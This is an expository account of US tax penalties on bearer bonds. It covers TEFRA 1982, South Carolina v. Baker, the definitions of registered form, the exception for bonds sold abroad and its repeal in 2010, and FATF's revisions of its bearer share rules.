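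The excise also affected companies that the other main penalty, the loss of a deduction, did not. A company with no taxable profit has no use for the deduction, but it still owes the $2 million. For such a company, the bearer bond would break even at an interest rate of about 7.65 percent, which is still a discount of 235 basis points.

The effect of these penalties on corporations is hard to judge, because most large corporations had switched to registered bonds well before 1982. The states are a much better test of that effect.

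### A $10 million state bond

A state pays no federal income tax, so it has no interest deduction to lose. But its bondholders pay no federal tax on their interest, which lets the state borrow at lower rates than a company could. Section 310(b)(1) removed the bondholders' exemption for any registration-required bond in bearer form.

Without the tax exemption, a state would have to offer enough interest to match what investors could earn after tax on other bonds. Someone who pays tax at a rate *t* gets the same after-tax income from an exempt bond at 8 percent as from a taxable bond at 8/(1 − *t*) percent. Congress had cut the top tax rate from 70 to 50 percent from the start of 1982 (Joint Committee on Taxation, *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981*, 1981). At 50 percent, the taxable bond would need to pay 16 percent. But the market rate depends on the buyers a state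 needs to sell the last of its bonds, and many of them pay tax at lower rates. Roberts found, based on the testimony of two witnesses, that states would have to pay 28 to 35 percent more interest without the exemption, which implies a tax rate of roughly 22 to 26 percent for those buyers.

A state that borrows $10 million at 8 percent pays $800,000 a year in interest. Losing the tax exemption would raise the rate to between 10.24 and 10.8 percent. The table compares the extra cost with the savings that the states attributed to the bearer form.

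| Source of the saving or cost | Yearly effect on a $10 million bond |
|---|---|
| Bearer discount of 5 to 15 basis points, claimed at the hearings | $5,000 to $15,000 saved |
| Bearer discount of 25 to 50 basis points, claimed by Governor Carey in 1982 | $25,000 to $50,000 saved |
| Loss of the tax exemption | $224,000 to $280,000 added |

Even on Carey's highest figure, a state would have lost more than four dollars for every dollar it saved, and on the highest figure from the hearings, almost fifteen. The losses exceed the savings by so much that the conclusion would hold even if the testimony behind the 28 to 35 percent were badly wrong. Roberts found that no state or local government had issued a bearer bond since the deadline.

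A state might have managed a small private sale of bearer bonds at the old rate to people who didn't intend to pay the tax. But a public issue needs many buyers, including banks and insurers that report their income. Investors in municipal bonds also expect a lawyer's opinion that the interest is exempt, and no competent lawyer could have given one for these bonds.

The federal government has no tax advantage to lose as a borrower, and taxing itself would achieve little. Section 310(a) therefore requires the Treasury and federal agencies to issue their registration-required debts in registered form. This was the only part of the scheme that worked as a direct ban.

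### From energy bonds to every public bond

Congress had already put conditions on the tax exemption for municipal bonds, but these concerned how cities used the money. In 1968 it limited industrial development bonds, which cities sell on behalf of private businesses, and in 1969 it restricted bonds whose proceeds a city would reinvest at a higher rate. The two acts of 1980, covering certain energy and housing bonds, were the first to make the exemption depend on whether a bond was in registered or bearer form.

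The congressional staff who explained the energy rule were particularly concerned about estates. Relatives sometimes removed bearer bonds from a dead person's belongings and left them off the estate tax return, and nobody could easily prove the person had owned them. The staff added that Congress didn't yet think it appropriate to require registration of all tax-exempt bonds, which suggested that it might do so later.

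In February 1982 the Treasury proposed registration for all industrial development bonds, which made up more than half of the municipal market. It also proposed limits on the purposes for which cities could sell them, and state officials put most of their effort into fighting those limits. About fifteen state and local officials testified, and five of them opposed registration. John Chapoton, the Assistant Treasury Secretary for tax policy, later told Roberts that the states' concerns about registration had not been significant. He was a witness for the government, but the states' testimony from 1982 broadly supports his account. Governor Bond of Missouri, for example, opposed registration but left it out of the summary of his main points.

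Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House tax committee, then introduced H.R. 6300, the first bill to require registration of nearly all debts with terms of more than a year, whether owed by the United States, a city or a company. It also let borrowers use book entry, which the 1980 rules had not specifically allowed. Chapoton supported the bill, with reservations about tax treaties and foreign investors. He said that no state or local representative had contacted him about the registration requirement before he testified.

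The House committee never sent H.R. 6300 to the full House. In July the Senate Finance Committee combined parts of it with a Senate bill on tax reporting and attached the result to H.R. 4961, an existing House bill, because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. The Senate allotted twenty hours to the debate and passed the bill on 23 July without anyone mentioning registration. Negotiators from the two chambers reported an agreed version on 17 August, and both chambers passed it two days later. The House vote was 226 to 207, according to *97th Congress > House > Vote 642* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Members were divided over a large package of tax and spending measures, and nobody discussed registration on the House floor, so the narrow margin is not evidence of opposition to it.

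South Carolina and the NGA later suggested that the Treasury had supported registration to please Rostenkowski or the securities industry. Roberts found no evidence of this. The chairman of the main trade association for municipal bond dealers had testified against the requirement in some detail.

The Senate Finance Committee's main argument was that the government could not run a fair system of reporting and withholding on taxable interest while large numbers of long-term bearer bonds were still being sold. Congress' *Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982* (1982) required payers to withhold 10 percent of most interest and dividends starting in July 1983, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Banks campaigned against withholding, and Congress repealed it in the summer of 1983, but the registration requirement survived. The committee had also planned to have interest on new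 tax-exempt bonds reported to the IRS, but the final act dropped that plan. For more than twenty years, Congress kept the register for municipal bonds but did without the routine reports that the register might have produced.

The requirement was due to take effect at the end of 1982, less than four months after President Reagan signed the act. By late October, many states and cities had told Congress and the Treasury that they couldn't be ready. Congress moved the municipal deadline to 30 June 1983 in the Technical Corrections Act of 1982.

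### *South Carolina v. Baker*

South Carolina asked the U.S. Supreme Court for permission to sue in February 1983, before the new deadline. It argued that Congress had interfered with the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. It also argued that states and the federal government have some immunity from each other's taxes, and that this immunity protects the interest on state bonds. The Court rejected both constitutional claims in April 1988 by seven votes to one, with Justice Kennedy not taking part.

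The Court treated section 310 as an outright ban on state bearer bonds when it considered the Tenth Amendment claim. The Treasury did not object, since it accepted Roberts' finding that the states had no practical choice. It argued that Congress could have banned the bonds directly.

The law on this question changed while the case was in progress. When South Carolina sued, a 1976 precedent still shielded traditional state functions from some federal regulation. In 1985 the Court overruled it in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* and held that states must rely mainly on the national political process, in which they are represented, for protection against Congress. A court might still step in if that process failed in some extraordinary way. But South Carolina hadn't alleged that anyone had kept it out of the process, or that Congress had singled it out and left it politically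 powerless, so the lack of debate over registration in 1982 did little to help its case.

The NGA raised a different objection, that Congress had commandeered the states' legislatures and officials by making them pass laws and set up registers on federal instructions. This complaint had some basis, since states had needed to rewrite dozens of statutes. The Court replied that section 310 regulated the states' own borrowing, under a rule that also applied to private borrowers, and didn't require states to regulate anybody else on Congress's behalf. A state often has to change its own laws before it can do something Congress regulates, and the Court saw no constitutional defect in that.

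South Carolina's claim of tax immunity was harder to reject, because the Court had held in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895) that Congress could not tax interest on state bonds. Roberts and the Treasury suggested that the Court could uphold section 310 without overruling *Pollock*, since the section taxed the interest only if a state chose the wrong form of bond. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a special tax on South Carolina's treasury would not become constitutional just because Congress offered to lift it if the state reorganised its government.

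So the Court had to decide whether Congress could tax state bond interest. It explained that *Pollock* had applied a broader rule, under which a tax on anyone's income from a contract with a government counted as a tax on that government. The same rule had once protected the salaries of state employees and the profits of people who leased state land. From the late 1930s on, the Court had abandoned these other immunities, and it saw no good reason to treat bondholders differently from employees. Under the modern doctrine, the federal government may tax people who do business with a state, even if the state ends up bearing the cost, as long as the tax doesn't discriminate against the state or those who deal with it. Section 310 did not discriminate, because it applied comparable rules to companies and to the United States itself. The Court overruled *Pollock*'s holding that state bond interest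 was immune from federal tax.

The tax was easier to uphold because it fell on bondholders. The 1 percent excise seems to have applied to state and local borrowers as well in the Senate Finance Committee's description of its bill, but the enacted law left them out. If a state had owed $2 million on a $10 million bond, the Court would have faced a tax on the state itself, for which the rules were less settled. South Carolina argued that the expense of keeping registers was itself a tax on the states. Roberts and the Court both rejected this argument, which would make almost any federal rule that costs a state money count as a tax.

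Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result but would have decided the Tenth Amendment claim on narrower grounds. He thought Roberts' finding that registration had little practical effect on the states was enough to settle it. This would have left open a challenge to a more burdensome rule.

O'Connor (1988) was the only dissenter in *South Carolina v. Baker*. She was less concerned with bearer bonds than with the power the Court had just given Congress to tax the interest on all state bonds. She argued that such a tax would raise states' borrowing costs for schools, roads and utilities by about a third, and that states would now depend on Congress's goodwill to avoid it. In the older cases that cut back tax immunity, the Court had checked whether a tax would seriously affect the government concerned, and had allowed it because the burden was slight or speculative, but here Roberts had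 found a large burden. She accepted that section 310 was fairly mild, but feared that Congress would erode the states' independence through a series of such measures.

Her objection to the Court's method is a good one, because the majority replaced a question about practical effects with a formal test that a tax could pass while making it much harder for states to borrow. However, the 28 to 35 percent was the cost of a tax that no state had paid or was likely to pay, because every state could avoid it by registering its bonds. In the nearly four decades since, Congress has not repealed the general exemption for municipal interest. That is some comfort to the states, but their protection depends on politics, which was O'Connor's complaint.

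### A tax penalty compared with a ban

The tax penalty gave Congress no constitutional advantage over a ban, and probably made the law more vulnerable to challenge. To defend an outright ban, the Treasury would only have had to win the Tenth Amendment argument. Because Congress used a tax, the government also had to persuade the Court to overrule a precedent more than ninety years old. O'Connor herself left open whether Congress could have required registration directly under its commerce power. Congress probably used tax law because the proposal came from the Treasury's tax officials and the two congressional tax committees, for whom tax law was the natural tool.

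Congress had used taxes to get rid of things before. After the Civil War, it put a 10 percent tax on notes issued by state banks, which passed from hand to hand as money. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), even though its only purpose was to drive the notes out of circulation. Congress placed the bearer bond excise in chapter 39 of the tax code. An earlier chapter 39, called "Regulatory Taxes", had covered white phosphorus matches, adulterated butter, narcotics and banknotes other than those of national banks.

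A penalty of this kind has practical advantages. It applies to the borrower when the bond is issued. At that point the borrower is known and wants something from the tax authorities, so nobody has to search for anonymous holders. A company's accountants and a city's lawyers do most of the enforcement, because they can see what issuing bonds in bearer form would cost. If a borrower breaks the rule, the bond remains a valid debt and an innocent buyer can still collect. Under a ban that made such bonds void, the buyer could lose everything because of the borrower's offence.

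A tax penalty deters only if it exceeds the benefit of breaking the rule, and its size can change for unrelated reasons. At today's corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the lost deduction in the example would be worth $210,000 a year instead of $460,000. The excise does not depend on the tax rate, and Congress has kept it. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Tax on issuer of registration-required obligation not in registered form*, uses the same formula as in 1982. The method also works only where there is a tax benefit to take away. Dividends are not deductible in the United States, so a company that issued bearer shares would have no deduction to lose. A government would need a new tax or a direct prohibition to stop it.

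These differences mattered little for state bonds, because the penalty so far exceeded any plausible benefit of issuing in bearer form that it stopped new issues as completely as a ban could have.

### The bonds already sold

Section 310 applied only to new bonds. The penalties for corporate bonds covered those issued after 31 December 1982, and states and cities could sell bearer bonds until June 1983. Older bonds remained valid, so holders could keep clipping coupons and selling the certificates privately, and the interest on old municipal bonds stayed exempt from tax. The section didn't require holders to exchange their bearer bonds for registered ones or to tell the government that they owned them.

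A penalty on borrowers couldn't have changed the form of bonds they had already sold. Congress could have put pressure on holders instead, for example by ending the exemption for any old bond that its owner had not registered by a certain date. But that would have penalised people who had bought an ordinary investment, and some of them would have missed the deadline because they didn't know about it.

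Leaving holders alone delayed the end of bearer bonds by decades. A twenty-year bond sold in June 1983 didn't mature until 2003, and a thirty-year bond until 2013. Someone with cash to hide in 1990 could still buy an old bearer bond from its owner. The DTC figure of more than $99 billion in municipal bearer bonds, from September 1985, gives some idea of how many remained more than two years after the deadline, though it excludes certificates kept at home or in a bank.

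Some bearer bonds disappeared sooner because issuers had the right to repay them early. Interest rates fell far enough after the early 1980s that a city paying 10 or 12 percent had good reason to do so and borrow again at a lower rate. The new bonds would have to be registered. Nobody planned this as part of the reform, but it presumably removed many of the bonds with the highest coupons well before they were due.

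TEFRA made old taxable bonds somewhat less anonymous. Anyone who paid $10 or more a year in taxable interest on a publicly offered bond generally had to give the IRS the recipient's name and address. The Senate Finance Committee expected that regulations might place this duty on the bank that cashed the coupon. Even a single half-yearly coupon on a $1,000 bond at 10 percent would exceed the threshold, since it was worth $50. The name in the report might still belong to someone cashing coupons for the owner. The rule excluded tax-exempt interest, so the owner of an old municipal bond could collect it without any report to the IRS until Congress ended that exception for interest paid after 2005.

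## Defining registered form and closing the exception for bonds sold abroad

Congress penalised bearer bonds in TEFRA but left most of the detail of their definition to the Treasury. Under the tax code, a bond counts as registered if its owner can transfer it only through a book entry that meets the Treasury's rules. In November 1982 the Internal Revenue Service issued temporary regulations that defined registered form more fully. Any bond that does not meet that definition is a bearer bond for tax purposes, however its certificate is labelled.

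### The tests

A bond is in registered form if its owner can transfer it only:

- by surrendering the certificate to the issuer or its agent, which reissues it to the buyer or gives the buyer a new one;
- through a book-entry system that the issuer or its agent maintains; or
- by either of these methods.

The register must cover both principal and interest. A few older bonds had registered principal but bearer coupons, and these fail.

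The word "only" also applies to the future, so a bond is a bearer bond today if anyone could transfer it by another method at any time before it matures, even if nobody ever does.

Read literally, this would cover almost every registered bond with a paper certificate, since a seller can endorse the certificate and hand it over without changing the register. *Bearer or Registered?* (2005), a tax lawyer's paper, proposes counting only transfers that the issuer must recognize. If the issuer can settle its debt by paying the person on the register, off-register sales wouldn't count. This seems sensible, since otherwise a borrower's tax bill would depend on what later holders might do with its bonds. Regulations that the Treasury proposed in 1988 but had not finalized by 2005 would instead charge the excise tax to whoever made the off-register transfer, as if that person had issued a new bearer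 bond.

### Certificates that never move

Investors now hold most international bonds through book entry. The issuer usually deposits a single global certificate with a custodian for Euroclear or Clearstream, clearing systems based in Belgium and Luxembourg. The certificate may be payable to bearer, but nobody expects to hand it over to a buyer.

It was doubtful that such a bond was in registered form, for two reasons. First, the regulations required the issuer or its agent to maintain the book-entry system, but a clearing system normally works for its member banks. Second, the bond's terms usually promised investors individual bearer certificates if the clearing system closed, and the rule about future transfers had no exception for unlikely events.

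The IRS addressed some of these cases in private rulings for particular borrowers. One, from 1993, concerned an issuer widely known to be Barclays. A custodian held the global bearer certificate, promised to pass it only to a successor, and issued registered receipts for it. If the clearing system closed, investors would get registered certificates. The IRS considered the whole arrangement and treated the bond as registered. Under British tax law, the classification depended only on the global certificate, so the bond was still a bearer bond and its interest was exempt from British withholding tax under the rules of the time.

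The World Bank got a similar ruling that year for an issue with two global certificates. One was registered, for an American clearing system. The other was in bearer form because the German clearing system couldn't accept a registered one. The IRS treated both as registered, reasoning that the bearer certificate was locked away and the World Bank was in effect keeping a register with one entry, the German clearing system.

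Some countries went further and abolished paper certificates. France still calls some of these "dematerialised" bonds *au porteur*, or bearer, but the term means only that the issuer can't see the list of holders. Euroclear France keeps the list and passes on the issuer's payments, so *Bearer or Registered?* classes the bonds as registered for American tax purposes. In 2006 the IRS treated bonds in a similar Japanese system as registered, even though investors would get bearer certificates if the system closed without a successor.

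### Bonds that can change form

The IRS was stricter when investors could obtain bearer certificates in ordinary circumstances. In 1983 it proposed that, for the issuer's interest deduction, a registered bond with this option should count as registered until a holder exercised the option. The holder would then have to certify that he was foreign or belonged to a permitted class of Americans. The IRS dropped the idea in 1984 because it expected a large market in bearer paper that Americans could easily buy. It reconsidered the question in *Registration Requirements with Respect to Certain Debt Obligations* (1990) and kept the strict rule, citing general concerns about tax compliance.

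The reason was that the government could regulate the first sale of a bearer bond but had little control over later sales. A registered bond that became a bearer bond five years after issue would avoid the checks on new issues.

This was inconvenient for borrowers that sold registered bonds in the United States and otherwise identical bearer bonds abroad. They wanted investors to be able to swap one for the other so that both groups could trade in a single larger market. But a registered bond that could be converted into a bearer bond counted as a bearer bond from the start, so selling it in the United States would bring the penalties. Allowing bearer bonds to be converted into registered bonds did not cause this problem.

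### Who knows the beneficial owner

Suppose an investor in Zurich holds $50,000 of a bond through a small private bank. That bank has an account at a larger bank, which is a member of Euroclear. A depositary holds the global certificate on behalf of Euroclear and Clearstream. If the certificate is registered, the issuer's register shows only the depositary or its nominee. Euroclear knows how much the larger bank holds, and the larger bank knows how much the private bank holds. Only the private bank knows the investor's name, and it may not know the beneficial owner if the investor is holding the bond for someone else. The chain of records is the same if the global certificate is payable to bearer.

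In 1982 congressional staff expected book-entry systems to leave an audit trail that would let the IRS find the ultimate owner of a bond at any time. The regulations don't require such a trail. In 1988 the IRS ruled that a bond held through the Depository Trust Company (DTC) could count as registered although DTC's records identified only its members. Euroclear and Clearstream were among those members, and in 2005 bank secrecy laws in Belgium and Luxembourg still restricted access to their records, except in cases such as tax fraud or criminal investigations.

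If a bond had to be traceable to count as registered, a huge volume of ordinary bonds would not have qualified, and the clearing systems might have owed a very large excise tax. *Bearer or Registered?* concludes that the legal distinction had little to do with whether a form of holding helped tax evaders. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to identify owners. However, a court with jurisdiction over an institution in the holding chain can still order it to freeze the bond, as it can with a bond at DTC.

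### Selling bearer bonds abroad

Congress exempted bearer bonds sold to foreigners because American borrowers had come to depend on foreign capital. Much of it came from the Eurobond market, in which international groups of banks sold bonds outside the control of any single country, mostly in bearer form. (The name has nothing to do with the euro, and many Eurobonds were in dollars.)

The exemption had three conditions. The issuer needed arrangements "reasonably designed" to ensure that only non-Americans bought the new bonds. The issuer could pay interest only outside the United States. The bond generally had to carry a printed warning that American holders would face tax penalties. To meet the first condition, issuers followed one of two procedures, TEFRA C or TEFRA D, named after the regulatory paragraphs that contained them.

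TEFRA C was for bond issues with almost no connection to the United States. The issuer had to sell the bonds entirely abroad, and neither it nor its underwriters could communicate with a prospective buyer if either side was in the United States. The issuer did not need certificates from buyers or the printed warning, but a single telephone call to or from someone in the United States could make it liable for the excise tax. American issuers could use TEFRA C only in a few situations involving overseas bank branches.

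Any issuer could use TEFRA D, which applied to bonds issued after 7 September 1990. It worked as follows:

1. For 40 days, the issuer and the firms distributing the bonds could not offer or sell them to Americans or to people in the United States, with exceptions for certain financial institutions. A distributor met this requirement if it promised to comply and had procedures to make sure its sales staff knew the rule, so one mistaken sale wouldn't make the issuer liable for the tax.
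2. The issuer usually began with a temporary global certificate. Neither it nor the distributors could deliver final certificates in the United States for bonds sold during the 40 days.
3. Before the issuer first paid interest or delivered final certificates, whichever came sooner, someone had to certify that the bonds belonged to non-Americans or permitted American holders. The owner's bank could do this, and a clearing system could combine its members' statements into one. Nobody had to name the owner.
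4. The issuer could then replace the temporary certificate with a permanent one. It had to keep the certification for four calendar years after the year in which it received it.

After the 40 days, investors could resell the bonds to Americans. From then on, the only deterrent was the tax penalties on holders, which meant little to someone hiding the bond from the IRS. *Bearer or Registered?* found no evidence that Americans held many bearer bonds, but this is only mildly reassuring because such holdings would have been hard to detect.

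Public enforcement was rare. The most notable case came in 1992, when Pakistan's government marketed bearer notes in the United States. An official at its central bank told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, "This is a way to launder the black money." The IRS took notice, and Pakistan withdrew the issue. Its later bonds for the American market were registered.

### More paperwork for registered bonds

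The United States also charged foreigners a 30 percent tax on interest from American borrowers, including companies that sold bonds abroad, and the payer had to withhold it. Many tax treaties reduced or removed this tax, but the owner of a bearer bond couldn't claim treaty benefits without giving up his anonymity.

Companies avoided the tax by borrowing through subsidiaries in the Netherlands Antilles. The subsidiary sold Eurobonds and lent the money to its American parent. A treaty exempted the interest the parent paid, and the Antilles taxed the subsidiary only on its margin, typically about one percentage point. The IRS was ambivalent, because the arrangement was hard to defend as tax policy but kept the Eurobond market open to American companies.

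In 1984 Congress exempted foreigners from the 30 percent tax on "portfolio interest", which covers nearly all interest except that on bank loans and loans between related parties. The holder of a registered bond generally had to supply a Form W-8 giving his identity and certifying that he was not American. For a bearer bond, the issuer only had to follow the TEFRA procedures, which could be met with anonymous certificates. A separate exception also freed these bearer bonds from interest reporting. American tax law therefore gave companies selling bonds abroad a reason to issue bearer bonds, even though it was supposed to discourage them.

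This made the uncertainty about global certificates a serious problem. If the IRS decided that a company's global bearer certificate was really in registered form, the foreign investors would lose their exemption, because nobody had collected Forms W-8 from them. American companies therefore gave investors the right to demand individual bearer certificates, to ensure that the bond counted as a bearer bond. The companies hoped nobody would use the right, since some clearing systems would then require them to print certificates for every investor. To discourage requests, they could, for example, honour them only if 20 percent of holders asked, or only during a week or so after the 40-day period and again just before maturity.

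TEFRA's penalties didn't apply to notes with terms of a year or less, but bearer notes with terms between 184 days and a year still had to follow the TEFRA procedures to qualify for the 1984 exemption. They therefore had to carry the printed warning about penalties for American holders, even though it was false for these notes.

### The Eurobond discount

Finnerty and Nunn (1985), in *Comparative Yield Spreads on US and $Eurobonds*, report that borrowers issued $2.0 billion of dollar Eurobonds in 1970, $13.6 billion in 1980, $39.0 billion in 1982 and $34.9 billion in 1983. Yearly issues of domestic American corporate bonds rose from $29 billion to $68 billion over the same period, so the Eurobond share of the combined total grew from about 6 percent to 34 percent. Estimates at the time suggested that individuals held about half of all dollar Eurobonds, mostly through accounts such as those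 at Swiss banks.

Finnerty and Nunn also tested whether these investors accepted lower yields. They started with more than 500 Eurobonds that offshore subsidiaries of American companies had issued between 1972 and 1982. They matched 173 of these with new domestic bonds issued at about the same time in the same type of industry, with the same credit rating and similar maturities and early repayment terms. They subtracted the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills from each bond's yield and compared the averages. The table shows how much less the Eurobonds yielded, in basis points.

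| Maturity | Aaa rating | Aa rating | A rating | Below A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 128 | 93 | 82 | 135 |
| 6 to 10 years | 6 | 110 | 149 | 139 |
| 11 to 15 years | 96 | 110 | 108 | 143 |

The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in every group except Aaa bonds of six to ten years. Each group had only 6 to 37 pairs, but the pattern was consistent. The difference averaged about 107 basis points over all 173 pairs, far more than the 5 to 15 that the American states claimed for municipal bearer bonds.

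This gap doesn't show how much investors would pay for anonymity, because the Eurobonds were free of withholding tax as well as in bearer form, while the domestic bonds were typically registered and could be subject to the tax. Finnerty and Nunn name both features as the likely cause but can't separate their effects. On a bond paying 10 percent, a 30 percent withholding tax costs a foreign investor 300 basis points if he can't reclaim it, so the tax alone could explain the whole gap. Eurobond investors also seem to have relied more on a company's general reputation than on its credit rating, which could have lowered the yields on bonds from well-known companies with weaker ratings.

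The 1984 exemption made a better test possible, because foreigners could now avoid the tax on either type of bond but had to identify themselves to do so on a registered one. A gap between new bearer and registered bonds that the same company sold abroad at the same time would be much better evidence of what investors paid for secrecy. But the bonds in Finnerty and Nunn's study all predate the exemption.

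### The 2010 repeal

Congress ended most of the exception in the Hiring Incentives to Restore Employment (HIRE) Act of 2010, as part of its measures against cross-border tax evasion. If an American company sold bearer bonds abroad that were issued after 18 March 2012, it would lose its interest deduction even if it followed the TEFRA procedures, and its foreign investors would lose the portfolio-interest exemption. If the company had promised to cover any withholding tax, paying investors $1 million of interest would cost it about $1.43 million, because it would have to withhold 30 percent of the full $1.43 million.

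The act kept the excise tax exception for bearer bonds sold to non-Americans, which matters mainly to foreign borrowers. A foreign company with no American taxable income has no deduction to lose, and the interest it pays is normally outside the American withholding tax. So it can still sell bearer bonds abroad without an American penalty if it follows TEFRA C or D, although an American who buys one faces the penalties for holders.

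American companies that used global certificates for their Eurobonds had previously needed to be sure that these counted as bearer bonds, but after the act they needed to be sure that they counted as registered. The New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) Tax Section's *Report on Registered Debt Following the HIRE Act* (2011) asked for guidance and urged the IRS to treat borderline cases as registered. It argued that this would help the IRS, because companies would have to collect Forms W-8 for bonds that had previously needed only anonymous certificates. Since most Eurobonds were already held in clearing systems, the forms were probably a bigger practical change than any reduction in paper bonds held outside those systems.

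### Notice 2012-20 and the 2017 proposal

In Notice 2012-20, the IRS (2012) accepted that a bond with a global bearer certificate is in registered form if the certificate is "effectively immobilized". This means that a clearing organisation or its custodian must hold the certificate and be unable to transfer it except to a successor on the same terms. Investors' interests must also be transferable only through the book-entry system of the clearing organisation or its agent.

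The bond's terms can still entitle investors to individual bearer certificates in three situations: the clearing organisation closes without a successor, the issuer defaults, or a change in tax law would hurt the issuer unless it issued bearer certificates. The NYSBA Tax Section had wanted the bond to keep its registered status even then. The IRS decided that the bond loses that status as soon as investors have the right to bearer certificates, whether or not anyone asks for one. It also let issuers use a simpler certification of foreign ownership for registered bonds issued before 2014, because banks in some foreign markets were not ready to pass on the forms.

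The IRS proposed permanent rules in September 2017, in its *Guidance on the Definition of Registered Form* (2017). The proposal would let a clearing organisation maintain the book-entry system in its own right, which would settle the old question of whether the clearing organisation was the issuer's agent. It would also no longer allow investors to receive bearer certificates when an issuer defaults. The IRS understood that investors might need certificates to sue the issuer, but thought these could be registered.

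The NYSBA Tax Section (2018) replied that some countries require bearer certificates and asked the IRS to keep the exception for defaults. It also noted that the proposal no longer mentioned custodians acting for a clearing organisation, although they often hold the global certificate. The omission looks like a drafting oversight, but it could cause an issuer to lose a tax deduction that depended on the wording.

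The proposal would also change which debts have to be registered, covering any debt "traded on an established market", a phrase it borrows from a rule about valuing debts. The NYSBA Tax Section objected that a dealer's non-binding price quote could meet this test, even for a private loan between related companies.

The Treasury does not appear to have finalized the 2017 proposal. If it has not, the tests still come from the temporary regulations that the IRS first issued in 1982. Issuers can also still rely on Notice 2012-20, including its exception for defaults, for bonds they issue before final regulations are issued.

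## Setting an international rule for bearer shares

Congress could push American borrowers into registered bonds because the borrowers wanted something from the American tax authorities, but a company with bearer shares may need very little from the country where its owner lives. Suppose a woman in a country that has banned bearer shares wants to own a flat there without her name appearing anywhere. She pays an agent abroad to set up a company in a country that still allows bearer shares, and the company buys the flat. The land registry at home shows the company's name, and the company registry abroad shows its directors, who may be the agent's employees. She keeps the share certificate in her desk drawer. If the police at home ask the foreign authorities who owns the company, the authorities can truthfully say they don't know.

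Her own country has some defences, because the flat is on its territory. It could refuse to register land in the name of any company with bearer shares. But officials would then have to know the company law of every country, and she could hold the flat through an ordinary company with registered shares, wholly owned by one with bearer shares. The country that sells such companies could stop the practice much more easily, but it earns fees from them and suffers little of the harm. If it acts alone, the agents can take their clients to another country.

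FATF tries to get around this by asking the same of every country. The G7 governments set it up in 1989, and its forty Recommendations range from customer checks at banks to the seizure of criminal assets. Recommendation 24 covers company ownership. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so FATF has to persuade or pressure each country to change its own law.

### Three versions of the rule

FATF adopted its first standard on company ownership in 2003. Under the standard, countries that allowed bearer shares were to take "appropriate measures" against their use in money laundering and be able to show that the measures were adequate, but FATF didn't specify what the measures should be.

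In 2012 FATF listed four ways a country could deal with bearer shares. It could prohibit them, convert them into registered shares, immobilise them with a regulated custodian, or require shareholders with a controlling interest to give their names to the company. Any one of these was enough, and the list was only a set of examples. The fourth option was by far the weakest, because it left the certificates in circulation and didn't apply to anyone with less than a controlling interest. It also relied on controlling shareholders to come forward, and a company that doesn't know who holds its shares can't easily tell when one of them has failed to do so.

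FATF removed most of this choice in March 2022. Its *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) gives two reasons: criminals were misusing companies on a significant scale, and FATF's own evaluations showed that countries were generally bad at preventing this. The table compares the three versions.

| | 2003 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearer shares | Allowed, with "appropriate measures" against misuse | Allowed, with safeguards such as custody or notification | Prohibited |
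| Existing bearer shares | Allowed, with "appropriate measures" against misuse | Could stay in circulation if controlling shareholders had to notify the company | Countries must have them converted or immobilised |
| Identifying the holder in the meantime | No specific rule | Controlling shareholders only, if the country chose that option | Every holder, before exercising any rights |

The change for existing shares probably matters more than the ban on new ones. If a country bans only new issues, as Congress did with bonds in 1982, a company formed the day before the ban could keep its bearer shares forever. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), one of the regional bodies that apply FATF's standards, calls this "grandfathering" in its *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part V* (2024) and lists ending it among the new requirements.

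Under immobilisation, bearer shares remain legal, but a custodian holds the certificates. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), the custodian must be a regulated financial institution or a supervised professional, such as a licensed company agent. It must fully identify the bearer when it receives the certificate, and the authorities must have timely access to its records. The arrangement resembles the vaults where American depositories kept bearer bonds, except that the law now requires holders to use a custodian.

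Until a certificate is converted or locked away, its holder must notify the company before voting or collecting a dividend. This rule works well for a trading company that pays dividends every year. The owner of the flat needs neither votes nor dividends, so the rule gives her no reason to come forward. She is affected only if she loses something she cares about when the conversion period ends, which FATF suggests could be after about two years.

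### What "without traceability" leaves out

The prohibition is narrower than it sounds because FATF defines bearer shares as physical certificates and "any other similar instruments without traceability". Under the American tax rules, a bond's status depended on how its owner could transfer it, whereas FATF's definition depends more on whether someone can find the owner, which is closer to what the police need to know.

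Several kinds of instrument therefore fall outside the rule:

- **Electronic bearer shares.** French shares *au porteur*, like the French bonds of that name, count as traceable because a custodian records the owner.
- **Some paper certificates in a depository.** They escape if the law gives the issuer a way to trace the holders through the chain of intermediaries. FATF says this happens "in very limited circumstances", for example when a central depository always holds the shares and investors have no right to individual certificates.
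- **Shares in listed companies.** A company on a stock exchange may keep its bearer shares and even issue new ones, provided that disclosure rules make its beneficial owners sufficiently transparent.
- **Rights to buy shares later.** Investors also call these warrants, but they confer no ownership until someone exercises them.

The exception for certificates in a depository makes sense, because an investor who can never withdraw a certificate can't hand it to anybody. FATF's example has no provision for withdrawal in an emergency, which the IRS accepted for bonds in Notice 2012-20.

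The listed-company exception is more debatable. Stock exchange disclosure rules typically apply only to large stakes, so someone who holds one percent may not have to disclose it. That person can't control the company but can still use the shares to store money. In practice, he most likely holds them through a bank that knows who he is, which is probably a better safeguard than the disclosure rules.

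The treatment of nominees is a bigger weakness. FATF's bearer share rule does not cover an electronic share entered "in the name of the owner or of a nominee". If the woman with the flat gives up her certificate and has her agent's employee entered as the shareholder, her company no longer has a bearer share, and her name still appears nowhere. FATF saw the problem and tightened the rules on nominees in the same revision. It also told countries to make companies keep information on their beneficial owners and to have a public body hold that information, or to find an equally efficient alternative. Without these other rules, the police would often still be unable to identify a company's owner after a ban on bearer shares.

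The revision also covers foreign companies for the first time. A country must assess the risks of companies formed abroad that have "sufficient links" with it, such as the one that owns the flat. This helps if the country where the company was formed does nothing, because the country where the property is located must also assess the risks.

### The consultation

FATF consulted the public twice in 2021, first on general policy between June and August and then on a draft that was open for comment until 3 December. The main decision seems to have been more or less made by the second round, since the draft, *R24 Beneficial Ownership Public Consultation* (2021), already told countries not to permit new bearer shares. The remaining dispute was mainly about details.

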